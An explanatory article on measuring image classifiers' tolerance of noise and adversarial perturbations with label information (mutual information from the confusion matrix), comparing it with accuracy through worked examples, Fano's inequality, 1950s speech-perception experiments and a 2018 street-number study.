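# Label information as a measure of how classifiers respond to input noise

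## What does it mean for a classifier to convey information about a label?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a house number, it returns one of the ten digits. People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly. Label information instead measures how many bits of uncertainty about the true label Y are removed by knowing the predicted label T. This is the mutual information between T and Y, written I(T;Y). In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) proposed plotting label information against the strength of a disturbance in the image to compare how well neural networks tolerate bad input.

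There is little direct evidence for that proposal, and most of it comes from this one workshop paper on street-number photographs. The quantity itself is much older. It comes from communication engineering, and hearing researchers were plotting it against noise in the 1950s.

### From a table of mistakes to a number of bits

A neural network learns to classify from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs mostly match the labels, and the weights then stay fixed. A tester runs the trained network on a test set of images that were not used in training. Each test image then has two labels: the true label Y, which came with the dataset, and the predicted label T, which the network returned. Most networks compute a score for every possible label and return the label with the highest score, so T doesn't show how far ahead that score was. Label information depends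 only on T and Y, so it doesn't measure the network's confidence.

A confusion matrix collects the results. In the notation of *The Eigenvalues Entropy as a Classifier Evaluation Measure* (2025), a recent paper on scoring classifiers, the entry in row i and column j is the number of items of class i that the classifier assigned to class j. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one particular mistake. Take an invented case with 120 images, 40 each of the digits 1, 7 and 8:

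| True label | Predicted 1 | Predicted 7 | Predicted 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

This classifier labels every 8 correctly but mistakes a quarter of the 1s and 7s for each other. Its accuracy is 100 out of 120, or 83%.

Turning the table into bits requires a measure of uncertainty, and Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied one in 1948. For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, he defined the entropy as

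H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is largest when all are equally likely. Shannon proved that, apart from a change of unit, no other formula meets three modest requirements: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and it gives the same total when one choice is split into two successive ones. He put little weight on the proof, though, and expected the definition to be justified by its implications.

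The label entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the true label before anyone has seen the prediction. In the invented case, the three digits are equally common, so H(Y) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Ten equally common digits would give 3.32 bits. Galloway and colleagues used a test set from the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) collection in which some digits are more common than others, so its label entropy is a little lower, at 3.2 bits.

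The conditional entropy H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after one has seen the prediction. It comes from the columns of the table. If the classifier above returns 8, the image is certainly an 8 and no uncertainty remains. If it returns 1, the image is a 1 with probability 30/40 and a 7 with probability 10/40, and a 75–25 split has an entropy of 0.811 bits. A prediction of 7 leaves the same amount. Each prediction occurs a third of the time, so H(Y|T) = (0.811 + 0.811 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.541 bits. Label information is the difference between the two entropies:

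I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T) = 1.585 − 0.541 ≈ 1.044 bits

An equivalent formula works cell by cell. Write p(t,y) for the share of all test images that have predicted label t and true label y, and p(t) and p(y) for the shares of each label on its own. Then

I(T;Y) = Σ p(t,y) log₂ [ p(t,y) / ( p(t) p(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all cells and empty cells count as zero. The fraction compares how often a pair of labels occurs with how often it would occur if prediction and truth were unrelated. For the cell of correctly labelled 8s that is 1/3 against 1/9, a ratio of 3, and the cell contributes 0.528 bits. The two cells with 30 images contribute 0.292 bits each. The two cells with 10 images hold fewer cases than chance would put there, so each of them subtracts 0.035 bits. The total is again 1.044. Single cells can be negative; the sum never is. (All of this treats the observed frequencies as if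 they were the true probabilities, which tends to overstate the information when the test set is small.)

### The two limits

If the prediction is independent of the truth, p(t,y) equals p(t)p(y) in every cell, so every logarithm is zero and so is label information. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second through noise so heavy that the received digits bear no relation to the transmitted ones. Half of them are still correct by chance. Counting correct digits would give a rate of 500 bits a second, although tossing a coin at the receiving end would do equally well, whereas the entropy formula gives zero. If milder noise corrupts one digit in a hundred, the formula gives 919 bits a second. Subtracting the expected errors would give 990, which is too high because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong.

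Label information is at most H(Y), which it reaches when the prediction fully determines the label, that is, when H(Y|T) = 0. Galloway and colleagues equate this condition with perfect predictive performance, which isn't quite right, because T can determine Y without being equal to it. If a classifier returned 7 for every 1 and 1 for every 7, but otherwise made no mistakes, anyone who knew about the swap could still recover the true label every time.

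Conditional entropy, which Shannon called equivocation, also has a practical meaning. Suppose an observer sees both the transmitted and the received symbols and sends corrections to the receiver over a second line. Shannon proved that suitable coding can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if the second line's capacity equals the conditional entropy, but not if it is lower. Correcting the invented classifier's outputs over a long run of images would take about 0.54 bits per image.

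### The classifier as a receiver

Shannon's model of a communication system has a source that produces a message, a transmitter that turns the message into a signal, a channel that carries the signal, a receiver that reconstructs the message, and a destination. In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) apply this model to classifiers. The label is the message and the image is the signal. Random noise, distortion or an attacker may alter the image before it reaches the classifier, which acts as the receiver and estimates the label from the image it receives.

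On this picture, the confusion matrix describes the entire route from Y to T. *Consonant recognition and the articulation index* (Allen, 2005) treats human listeners the same way, with a matrix that records how often each spoken sound is reported as each possible sound. Low label information can therefore mean either that the noise wiped the digit out of the image or that the digit is still there and the network failed to extract it. In either case, the prediction can never carry more information about the label than the image does. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) describes a method based on this inequality, which neuroscientists use and which the paper credits to Treves. They compute the mutual information of a classifier's confusion matrix and take it as a lower bound on the information in the data the classifier used.

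The comparison has limits. Xie and colleagues point out that engineers design the transmitter in a communication system, whereas physical laws determine how a label becomes an image. The most important difference, in their view, is that a great many signals stand for the same message. A spoken sentence varies with the speaker's pitch, accent and loudness, and a painted 7 varies with typeface, colour and lighting. The receiver has to ignore this variation. Label information also differs from channel capacity. Shannon defined capacity as the highest rate that any choice of source could achieve, while label information uses the label frequencies found in the test set.

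Gaussian noise is the standard random disturbance. A computer independently draws a number for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean zero and adds it to the pixel's value. The standard deviation sets the strength of the noise. Engineers call this additive white Gaussian noise, or AWGN. The noise does not depend on the label, such as whether the image shows a 1 or a 7, or on the network. Xie and colleagues treat it as established that modern classifiers remain highly accurate even in very noisy conditions.

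An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that an attacker computes to alter the classifier's prediction. Typically the attacker works out how the network's scores respond to small changes in each pixel, then changes the pixels in the direction that favours a wrong label. The basic iterative method, one of the attacks Galloway and colleagues tested, repeats this step many times. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or a particular one. According to Xie and colleagues, many successful attacks change the image too little for a person to notice. Galloway and colleagues distinguish adversarial perturbations from Gaussian noise because they depend on what the image shows and so can be correlated with the label. In Shannon's terms, such a perturbation is arguably distortion rather than noise. He used "distortion" for the case in which the same transmitted signal always produces the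 same received signal, and an attack that follows a fixed recipe against a fixed network always changes a given image in the same way. Such distortion is reversible in principle, as long as no two transmitted signals produce the same received signal.

### Sixteen consonants in noise

The clearest early model for an information curve comes from speech research. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) studied how noise affects the perception of English sounds. Earlier studies had almost always reported the percentage of words that listeners heard correctly, which treats all errors as the same. Miller and Nicely suspected that the errors followed a pattern, and that this pattern would reveal something about how people perceive speech.

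Five women took turns reading lists of nonsense syllables aloud while the other four listened. Each list had 200 syllables, read at about one every 2.1 seconds, and each syllable was one of 16 consonants followed by the vowel of "father". All 16 consonants were equally likely. The listeners had to write down a consonant for every syllable, guessing if necessary. Four listeners, five talkers and 200 syllables gave 4,000 responses for each condition, roughly 250 per consonant. The experimenters kept the noise at a constant level and turned the speech up or down to produce six signal-to-noise ratios from −18 to +12 decibels (a lower ratio means that the noise is stronger relative to the speech). They set these ratios by the loudest part of each syllable, the vowel, so the ratios for the consonants themselves were lower.

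Miller and Nicely computed what they called the transmission for each confusion matrix, using the cell-by-cell formula above with spoken and written consonants in place of true and predicted labels. With 16 equally likely consonants, its upper limit is 4 bits. They also computed it for single features of speech by merging rows and columns. One such feature is voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords that separates "b" from "p". Merging the seven voiceless consonants into one class and the nine voiced ones into another gives a two-by-two table with an upper limit of 0.989 bits. Place of articulation, the position in the mouth where the sound forms, has three classes and an upper limit of 1.546 bits. The percentages in the table below are calculated from their counts of correct responses.

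| Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Correct responses | All consonants (bits, of 4.000) | Voicing (bits, of 0.989) | Place (bits, of 1.546) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −18 | 7.8% | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| −12 | 27.0% | 0.959 | 0.516 | 0.058 |
| −6 | 46.5% | 1.834 | 0.797 | 0.249 |
| 0 | 71.6% | 2.797 | 0.944 | 0.578 |
| +6 | 83.4% | 3.226 | 0.951 | 0.856 |
| +12 | 90.9% | 3.546 | 0.956 | 1.090 |

At −18 decibels the listeners did barely better than the 6.25% expected from guessing, and they received almost no information. At −12 decibels they received about half of the available information about voicing, but only 4% of the information about place. Nasality, which distinguishes "m" and "n" from the other consonants, resisted noise about as well as voicing. Affrication (the hiss of sounds such as "f" and "s") and duration fell in between, though nearer to place. Miller and Nicely estimated that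 listeners could identify voicing and nasality at noise levels about 18 decibels higher than those at which they could identify place. So someone who misheard "p" in heavy noise was likely to write "t" or "k" and unlikely to write "b".

Miller and Nicely also tested frequency filters, and the results show why the kind of disturbance matters as much as its strength. Listeners got about 27% of the syllables right in three conditions. They identified 1,059 of 4,000 when they heard only the band from 200 to 300 cycles per second, 1,087 when they heard only 3,000 to 5,000 cycles, and 1,080 when they heard the full band in noise at −12 decibels. Yet the transmission was 1.155 bits for the low band, 0.624 for the high band and 0.959 for the noise. Removing the high frequencies left sounds that resembled one another in predictable ways, whereas removing the low ones made the consonants nearly inaudible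 and scattered the errors almost at random.

The ranking of the features has not held up as well as the method. Lovitt and Allen (2006), in *50 Years Late*, repeated the noise test with 18 recorded talkers and 23 listeners who had an hour's training, whereas the 1955 crew had been heavily trained and knew one another. The results for nasality, affrication and duration were similar, but voicing and place changed positions, with voicing now the least robust of the five features and place the second most robust. Lovitt and Allen attributed the reversal to the talkers and listeners. A curve of this kind describes a particular set of signals and a particular receiver, so one should be cautious about treating it as a fact about the noise alone. Allen also criticized the feature analysis because the experimenter has to choose the groups of sounds beforehand, and the mutual information does not explain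 how those groups form.

### From listeners to neural networks

By 2018, researchers in several fields had used the same calculation. *The Ising decoder* (2010), on reading out the activity of large groups of neurons, used it alongside the percentage of correctly decoded trials as a compact summary of the confusion matrix. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* (2011) applied it directly to scoring classifiers. Galloway and colleagues added adversarial attacks, testing several of them as well as random noise. They studied a small convolutional network (a common type of network for images) that reads house numbers, whereas Miller and Nicely studied listeners. They do not cite Miller and Nicely, and credit the measure to Shannon and a 1999 paper on the "information bottleneck" method, but their plots have the same axes as the 1955 ones, with transmitted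 information on the vertical axis and signal-to-noise ratio on the horizontal.

Galloway and colleagues wanted a whole curve because engineers assess fault tolerance that way. A fault-tolerant system keeps to its specification even when some of its parts fail. To measure this tolerance, engineers induce increasingly severe faults and watch how performance declines. In safety-critical uses, they want the decline to be gradual and similar across types of fault. Most work on the fault tolerance of neural networks had dealt with internal faults, such as the loss of individual neurons. Galloway and colleagues proposed treating the input as a source of faults too, including adversarial perturbations. They also tested rotated images, smoothly warped images, and "fooling images" that start from pure noise.

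They contrast this with the convention in their field at the time, which was to report a network's error rate under perturbations of one fixed maximum size. That error rate doesn't show how the network behaves at other sizes, and a defence can be tuned to the size tested. The objection is fair, but it only supports measuring over a range of sizes, and plotting accuracy over that range would answer it just as well. The case for plotting information in bits instead has to come from the errors, and from whether it matters which wrong label the network returns.

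## What does label information show that accuracy does not?

Accuracy uses only the diagonal of the confusion matrix, so every mistake counts the same, whichever wrong label the classifier returns. Label information also depends on the cells off the diagonal. Galloway and colleagues write that wrong predictions convey more information the more predictable they are. The range of label information possible at a given accuracy can be calculated exactly.

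### Three classifiers with 90% accuracy

In a hypothetical example, a test set has 9,000 digit images, 900 of each digit, so the entropy of the labels is H(Y) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Three classifiers each label 8,100 of these images correctly and differ only in their mistakes.

The "even" classifier mislabels 90 images of each digit, giving each of the nine wrong labels to ten of them. When it returns 4, the image is a 4 with probability 0.9, and each of the other nine digits has a probability of 1/90.

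The "neighbour" classifier also gets 90 images of each digit wrong, but its wrong answer is always the next digit up (0 for a 9). When it returns 4, the image is a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.1.

The "merging" classifier labels every 7 as a 1 and makes no other mistakes. When it returns 1, the input is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. Any other label identifies the digit with certainty.

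| Classifier | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Label information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 90% | 0.79 | 2.54 |
| Neighbour | 90% | 0.47 | 2.85 |
| Merging | 90% | 0.20 | 3.12 |

The merging classifier labels one fifth of all images as 1, and each of these leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the average over all images is 0.20 bits.

The extra information helps a user who can check predictions against a second source, such as a program with a list of the house numbers that exist in a street. If the neighbour classifier returns 4, the program has one alternative to consider, and with the even classifier it has nine. A user who accepts every prediction gains nothing, because in all three cases the returned label is already the best guess (for the merging classifier it ties with 7), so no relabelling would raise the accuracy above 90%.

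The merging classifier has the highest label information but never recognizes a 7, so either of the other classifiers would be better for finding 7s. Like accuracy, label information is an average over the test set, so it can be high even when a classifier fails completely on one class.

### The least information at a given accuracy

The even classifier conveys the least information that 90% accuracy allows here. This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Write e for the error rate, K for the number of classes, and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e) for the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability e. Then

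H(Y|T) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K−1)

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain Fano's inequality by resolving the uncertainty about the true label in two steps. The first step is to ask whether the prediction is correct, which has an uncertainty of h(e). If it is correct, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, K−1 labels remain, with an uncertainty of at most log₂(K−1). The uncertainty reaches that maximum only when the remaining labels are equally likely, as they are for the even classifier. For ten classes and 10% errors, the two steps give 0.469 + 0.1 × 3.170 ≈ 0.786 bits.

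Subtracting both sides from H(Y) turns this into a floor for label information:

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log₂(K−1)

Classifiers can reach the floor. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states Fano's bound as the exact maximum of the conditional entropy for any error rate up to 1 − 1/K, which is 90% for ten classes. Scarlett and Cevher also give a simpler version for equally common classes, I(T;Y) ≥ (1−e) log₂ K − 1, which replaces h(e) with its largest possible value of 1 and K−1 with K. This version is much weaker when K is small. It gives a floor of only 1.99 bits for the three classifiers, and its floor for two classes is negative, which is useless because information is never negative.

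There is also an upper bound on label information, which *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik, 2018) credits to Kovalevsky and others. If the error rate e is below one half, and the label a classifier returns is always the most likely true label given that prediction, then H(Y|T) is at least 2e. At 90% accuracy that is 0.2 bits, which the merging classifier achieves. With ten equal classes and 10% errors, the condition about the most likely label always holds. For example, if the images labelled 1 included more 7s than 1s, those 7s and the 1s labelled as something else would add up to more than 900 errors, and the classifier makes only 900. So label information at 90% accuracy must lie between 2.54 and 3.12 bits.

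### How close the street-number networks come to the floor

Galloway and colleagues trained their network with and without weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. On undisturbed images, the version with weight decay reached about 90% accuracy and 2.50 bits of label information, and the version without it reached about 94% and 2.75 bits. The label entropy was 3.2 bits, so Fano's inequality gives a minimum label information of 2.41 bits at the first accuracy and 2.68 bits at the second.

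Both networks are therefore within 0.1 bits of the floor, while the ceilings are near 3.0 and 3.1, so their mistakes on clean images must be close to evenly spread. The small excess over the floor may be due to chance. The sample had 1,000 images, so the first network made about 100 mistakes, and 100 mistakes scattered at random over the 90 wrong cells of a ten-by-ten table would not be spread evenly. Rounding also matters a little, since a change of half a percentage point in accuracy moves the first network's floor by about 0.03 bits.

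The floors also differ by 0.27 bits, about as much as the two measured values do (0.25 bits). So on clean images, label information ranks the two networks as accuracy does and adds very little. If it adds more, it must do so on disturbed images.

At the mildest noise level in Miller and Nicely's consonant experiment, human listeners got 90.9% of the consonants right, about the same as the first network. With 16 consonants, that accuracy guarantees only about 3.20 bits, but the listeners received 3.55, so their mistakes were far more patterned than the network's. The difference is larger at −12 decibels, where 27% correct responses guarantee only about 0.31 bits and the listeners received 0.96, so accuracy would have missed most of the information they received.

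### Right answers under the wrong names

At lower accuracies the ceiling disappears. With ten equal classes, a classifier that swaps 1s and 7s but is otherwise perfect has 80% accuracy and conveys the full 3.32 bits, more than is possible at 90% accuracy. Now let it shift every digit up by one, so that it calls 0s 1s, 1s 2s and so on, with 9s becoming 0s. It never returns a correct label, and it still conveys 3.32 bits. Cheng, Lian and colleagues, in *Evaluating Capability of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification via Information Plane*, use this same shift to show that information does not always rise with accuracy. (It is more than a thought experiment: the fixed-target attack that Galloway and colleagues tested can push a network into this state.)

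Correcting a classifier's mistakes can lower its label information. Suppose the classifier that swaps 1s and 7s is changed so that it labels half the 1s and half the 7s correctly and still swaps the rest. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but label information falls from 3.32 to 3.12 bits, because a prediction of 1 or 7 used to identify the digit with certainty and now leaves both digits equally likely. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* proves that this can happen in general, and treats it as an intrinsic shortcoming of such measures for ranking classifiers.

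Ignoring label names is appropriate when the names are arbitrary. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses an algorithm to sort texture photographs into 47 clusters according to how a neural network represents them, then compares the clusters with 47 texture classes. Cluster 12 need not correspond to class 12, so accuracy has no meaning until someone matches the clusters to the classes. Mutual information needs no matching, and its maximum here is about 5.5 bits. The researchers computed it for five layers in each of 12 networks.

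Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, likewise count it as a merit that the measure ignores the names of groups when comparing two ways of dividing the same objects. They also found that this can mislead, because an algorithm that puts every object into its own group gets the highest possible score, although its output contains no information about the true groups. The usual formula assumes that the reader already has the table linking the two sets of groups, and in this extreme case the table alone shows which true group each object belongs to. The problem is much milder for a digit classifier, which can return only ten labels, but label information still measures how much a prediction adds for someone who already knows the confusion matrix.

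That assumption can make the measure misleading. A postal machine that reads every 4 as a 5 will send letters to the wrong house, even though its mistakes are regular. If the fault is permanent, a technician can find it with a few labelled images and rename the outputs. Accuracy below chance, which is 10% for ten digits, is a sign that renaming will help. Each image is correct under exactly one of the ten possible shifts of the names, so the accuracies under the ten shifts add up to 100%. If the current accuracy is below 10%, at least one other shift must give more than 10%. But if the pattern of errors depends on a disturbance that comes and goes, the operator would need a separate table for each kind and strength of disturbance, and would have to know which one applied to each image. High label information at low accuracy is of little use to someone who has to act on the stated label.

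### When some classes are rare

Unequal classes produce the opposite failure, in which accuracy is high but the predictions carry no information. Suppose 95% of a set of medical scans are healthy. A program that always returns "healthy" has 95% accuracy but conveys zero bits, since its output never varies. A second program flags every diseased scan but also flags a tenth of the healthy ones. Its accuracy is lower, at 90.5%, but it conveys 0.15 of the available 0.29 bits. *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2014) discusses this problem, usually called the accuracy paradox. It examines every possible confusion matrix of a given size for two, three and four classes, and finds that matrices with high accuracy can transmit little or no information. Fano's inequality would rule this out if the classes were equally common, but the matrices include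 cases with very unequal classes, for which H(Y) is already small.

*Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* uses an example from the physicist David MacKay. Two classifiers each sort 100 cases, 90 negative and 10 positive, and may decline to answer when unsure. Both get 83 cases right, get 6 wrong and decline 11, so their accuracy and refusal rate are the same. But the first finds nine of the ten positives and the second finds only five. Calculated from the paper's counts, the first conveys 0.275 bits of label information and the second 0.250, so the measure ranks the first higher without anyone having to set a penalty for missed positives.

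This is convenient when nobody knows how harmful each kind of error is, but those harms still matter. Label information weights each kind of error according to how common the classes are, and those weights may not match the ones a hospital would choose.

### Ranking real classifiers by information

Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno re-scored a 2011 competition in which ten entrants used magnetic recordings of brain activity to identify which of five kinds of video a person was watching. Three kinds were short clips (screen savers, scenery and football) and two were long ones (a Mr. Bean episode and a Chaplin film). The official winner had 68.0% accuracy, and its predictions conveyed 0.95 bits of information out of about 2.31 available. An entry with 62.2% accuracy conveyed 1.03 bits, and another with 63.2% conveyed 1.02, so the winner ranks third by information. The 62.2% entry made more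 mistakes than the winner but was better at distinguishing the short clips from the long ones.

Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno argue that recovering this structure is as worthy a goal as avoiding errors. They recommend using information as the measure when correct labels aren't the main concern, such as when a classifier is one component of a larger diagnostic system. That seems right for a researcher who wants to know what the brain signals distinguish. But the competition's task was to identify the correct video, and the winner did that more often.

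They also propose a score called entropy-modulated accuracy, which is 1 divided by 2 to the power H(Y|T). This is the chance of guessing correctly among equally likely classes whose number matches the remaining uncertainty. The official winner's score is 0.39. They describe the score as a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, but, like label information, it does not depend on which name the classifier gives each class. A classifier that shifts every digit by one scores 1, even though its accuracy is 0.

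Cheng and colleagues found a similar reversal in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with four convolutional layers ended at 70.5% accuracy and 2.84 bits of label information, while one with six layers reached 78.1% and 2.47 bits. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because T there stands for the network's ten output probabilities, each sorted into one of ten intervals, and so includes the network's confidence as well as its predicted label. T can then take a great many values, and if most of them occur only a few times in the data, each will seem to go with a single label by chance and the formula will overstate the information. Cheng and colleagues met this problem in wider layers, where the result came out close to H(Y) regardless. Their figures suggest that it may persist in the last layer, since the outputs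 of the four-layer network were much more varied, with about 8.8 bits of information about the input image against 4.9 for the six-layer network.

Researchers have kept looking for a better single score. *The Eigenvalues Entropy as a Classifier Evaluation Measure*, from 2025, lists mutual information among the existing options and proposes an alternative that first rescales the confusion matrix so that large classes don't dominate. Unlike label information, the new score depends on which names the classifier gives the classes. Its formula gives about 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the classifier that shifts all ten digits. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* compared 24 information-based scores and found that none had all the properties it considered desirable. *Enhancing Confusion Entropy (CEN) for binary and multiclass classification* similarly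 concludes that entropy-modulated accuracy and related scores each capture only one aspect of a classifier's performance.

For comparisons between data sets, Jerdee and colleagues recommend dividing the information by the entropy of the true labels alone, which would put the two street-number networks at 78% and 86% of their maximum. Many studies divide by a quantity that also depends on the predictions, and in tests on algorithms that find communities in graphs, this choice affected which algorithm ranked best. Galloway and colleagues report the information in bits, without dividing it. Most of their plots also show accuracy as a dashed line, so a reader can see where a network's wrong predictions still give information about the true label.

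## How is a curve of label information against noise drawn?

Each point on an information curve needs its own confusion matrix, so a tester has to run the whole test set again at every strength of the disturbance:

1. Train the network and fix its weights. Choose the test images and prepare them all in the same way.
2. Choose a kind of disturbance, such as Gaussian noise, and a strength.
3. Disturb every test image at that strength. Gaussian noise needs fresh random numbers for each image, and an attack needs a separate computation for each image.
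4. Run the network on the disturbed images and record the label it returns for each.
5. Fill in the confusion matrix. The true label remains the one that came with the original image, whatever the disturbance did to the picture.
6. Compute I(T;Y) from the matrix and plot it against the strength.
7. Go back to step 2, keep the same kind of disturbance, choose another strength, and continue until the curve covers the range of interest.

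A second kind of disturbance gives a second curve. The two curves can be compared only if the network and test images are the same for both, and the strength of both disturbances can be measured on the same scale.

### The scale of strength

Galloway and colleagues measure strength by the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. Write x for the list of pixel values in an image, δ for the list of changes that the disturbance makes to them, and ‖·‖ for the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Galloway and colleagues then use

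SNR = 20 log₁₀(1 + ‖x‖/‖δ‖)

in decibels. The usual formula is 20 log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), without the 1. The two scales nearly agree for weak disturbances and come apart for strong ones:

| ‖x‖/‖δ‖ | Usual SNR (dB) | 2018 SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | −20 | 0.8 |

As the disturbance grows without limit, the usual scale falls to minus infinity, while the 2018 scale approaches 0 dB. The 2018 scale's limit gives the plot a natural end, but the scale also squeezes the noisy part of the curve into a few decibels. Miller and Nicely's listening tests ran from −18 to +12 dB on the usual scale, which would be 1.0 to 13.9 dB on the 2018 scale. Where the disturbance is as large as the image, one decibel on the usual scale takes up only half a decibel on the 2018 scale, so the same loss of information looks twice as steep.

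The 2018 paper doesn't always follow its own formula. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on data with a standard deviation of 1, it gives an SNR of 20 dB, which is the result of the usual formula. The two formulas differ by only 0.8 dB here, which hardly matters, but the difference can matter more when the noise is strong, so it helps to check which formula each paper used before comparing such points.

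### Why the mean brightness has to go

Adding the same amount to every pixel brightens a picture without making the digit easier to read. It also increases ‖x‖, so the SNR rises even though the noise is no smaller.

For example, an image might have pixel values between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and a disturbance might move every pixel up or down by 8/255, or about 0.031. Root-mean-square values can replace the norms because the number of pixels cancels out of the ratio. With the mean included, the image's root-mean-square value is √(0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.559, which is 17.8 times the disturbance, so the SNR is 25.0 dB. With the mean subtracted, the root-mean-square value is 0.25, so the ratio drops to 8.0 and the SNR to 18.0 dB.

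The shift also varies from image to image. With the mean left in, a darker image with the same contrast and a mean of 0.2 would have an SNR of 21.0 dB, and a brighter one with a mean of 0.8 would have 28.9 dB. Galloway and colleagues therefore subtract each image's mean. They also recommend scaling each image to unit variance, which gives all the images the same norm, so noise of a given size gives the same SNR for each.

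They also argue that the common practice of scaling pixels to between 0 and 1 without subtracting the mean somewhat harms the network. In their experience, it contributes to very confident predictions on images of white noise. They would normally have removed the correlations between neighbouring pixels too, but on many of the street-number images this destroyed the gradual changes in brightness that the network needed to recognize the digit.

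Pixel limits also complicate the noisy end of the curve. If the example image's perturbed pixels must stay between 0 and 1, no perturbation can bring its SNR below 2.5 dB. Clipping out-of-range values would also make the noise non-Gaussian.

### The street-number experiment

Each image in the SVHN collection is 32 pixels square and labelled with the digit in the centre, though parts of neighbouring digits are often visible at the sides. Galloway and colleagues converted the colour images to greyscale with a standard television formula, subtracted the means, and randomly selected 1,000 test images for their curves.

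Their network has three convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image, and a final layer that turns 256 numbers into ten scores. It has about 181,000 adjustable parameters. They adapted it from a tutorial for CleverHans, a software library of attacks, and halved the number of filters in the first layer. They trained it for 50 passes through the data, both with and without weight decay, and weighted mistakes on rare digits more heavily than mistakes on common ones.

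This classifier was weak even for its time. Galloway and colleagues report an average accuracy of about 90.4% over five training runs, compared with 98.7% for a leading method. They argue that behaviour on unforeseen inputs is the greater danger, because a designer knows the test accuracy in advance and can tell users about it. That justifies studying the disturbed images, but it doesn't show that a network with 98.7% accuracy would produce similar curves.

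### How the attack works

The main attack is the basic iterative method (BIM), which changes the image in small steps. Each step uses the gradient of a loss, a number that is large when the network gives a chosen label a low score. The attacker moves the image along the gradient to raise the loss, or against it to lower the loss. The gradient changes with the image, so the attacker recomputes it before every step, and stops when the perturbation reaches the permitted size or the attack succeeds.

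The two forms of BIM measure the size of a perturbation differently. The L2 form limits the Euclidean norm of the whole perturbation and makes the largest changes to the pixels that most affect the loss. The L-infinity form limits the largest change to any single pixel. It typically uses only the sign of the gradient at each step, so it changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that barely affect the result. Changing those pixels still lowers the SNR, which depends on the Euclidean norm. Galloway and colleagues found, as they expected, that the L-infinity form needed more distortion to do the same damage.

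They gave the attack three different objectives:

- The untargeted attack ("miscls" in their plots) tries to make the network return any label except the true one. It raises the loss for the true label and leaves the choice of wrong label to the network.
- The fixed-target attack ("one-tgt") assigns one wrong label to each digit, namely the next digit up (0 for a 9). It lowers the loss for the assigned label.
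- The all-targets attack ("all-tgt") pushes each image towards each of the nine wrong labels in turn, so 1,000 images yield 9,000 attacked copies.

All three can bring accuracy down to zero, but they fill different cells of the confusion matrix, so their information curves differ.

A tester can add Gaussian noise of any size, but can strengthen a BIM attack only while there is a gradient to follow. In the network trained without weight decay, the gradients vanished before the attack reached the lowest SNR on the scale, so that network's attack curves stop early.

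### Disturbances that need another scale

Some of the disturbances in the 2018 paper move parts of the picture instead of adding something to it. The ADef algorithm warps the image by giving each pixel a small displacement that varies smoothly across the image. Galloway and colleagues used it to induce either any wrong label or the label that the network rated least likely. They also rotated the images, by at most 30 degrees because larger rotations would have pushed too much of the digit out of the frame.

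Pixel differences are a poor guide to how severe a deformation or rotation is. If a sharp black-and-white edge moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel along the edge may switch from black to white, though a person would hardly notice the move. Galloway and colleagues therefore plotted label information against the maximum size of the displacement field for deformations, and against the angle for rotations. They consider the choice of units unimportant for their analysis. This is true when comparing two networks under the same deformation, but these plots can't show whether a network tolerates deformation better than noise.

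### What the signal-to-noise ratio leaves out

Two disturbances with the same SNR have the same total size relative to the image. They may have little else in common.

One difference is spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness varies across the picture. Broad shapes have low spatial frequencies, and fine grain has high ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) describes a test that adds a single wave pattern of fixed size to each image, at each frequency in turn. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, ran a similar test on 1,000 SVHN test images that their network had classified correctly. Low-frequency patterns caused many errors and high-frequency ones caused few. A network trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are the same size as SVHN's images, was sensitive to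 both.

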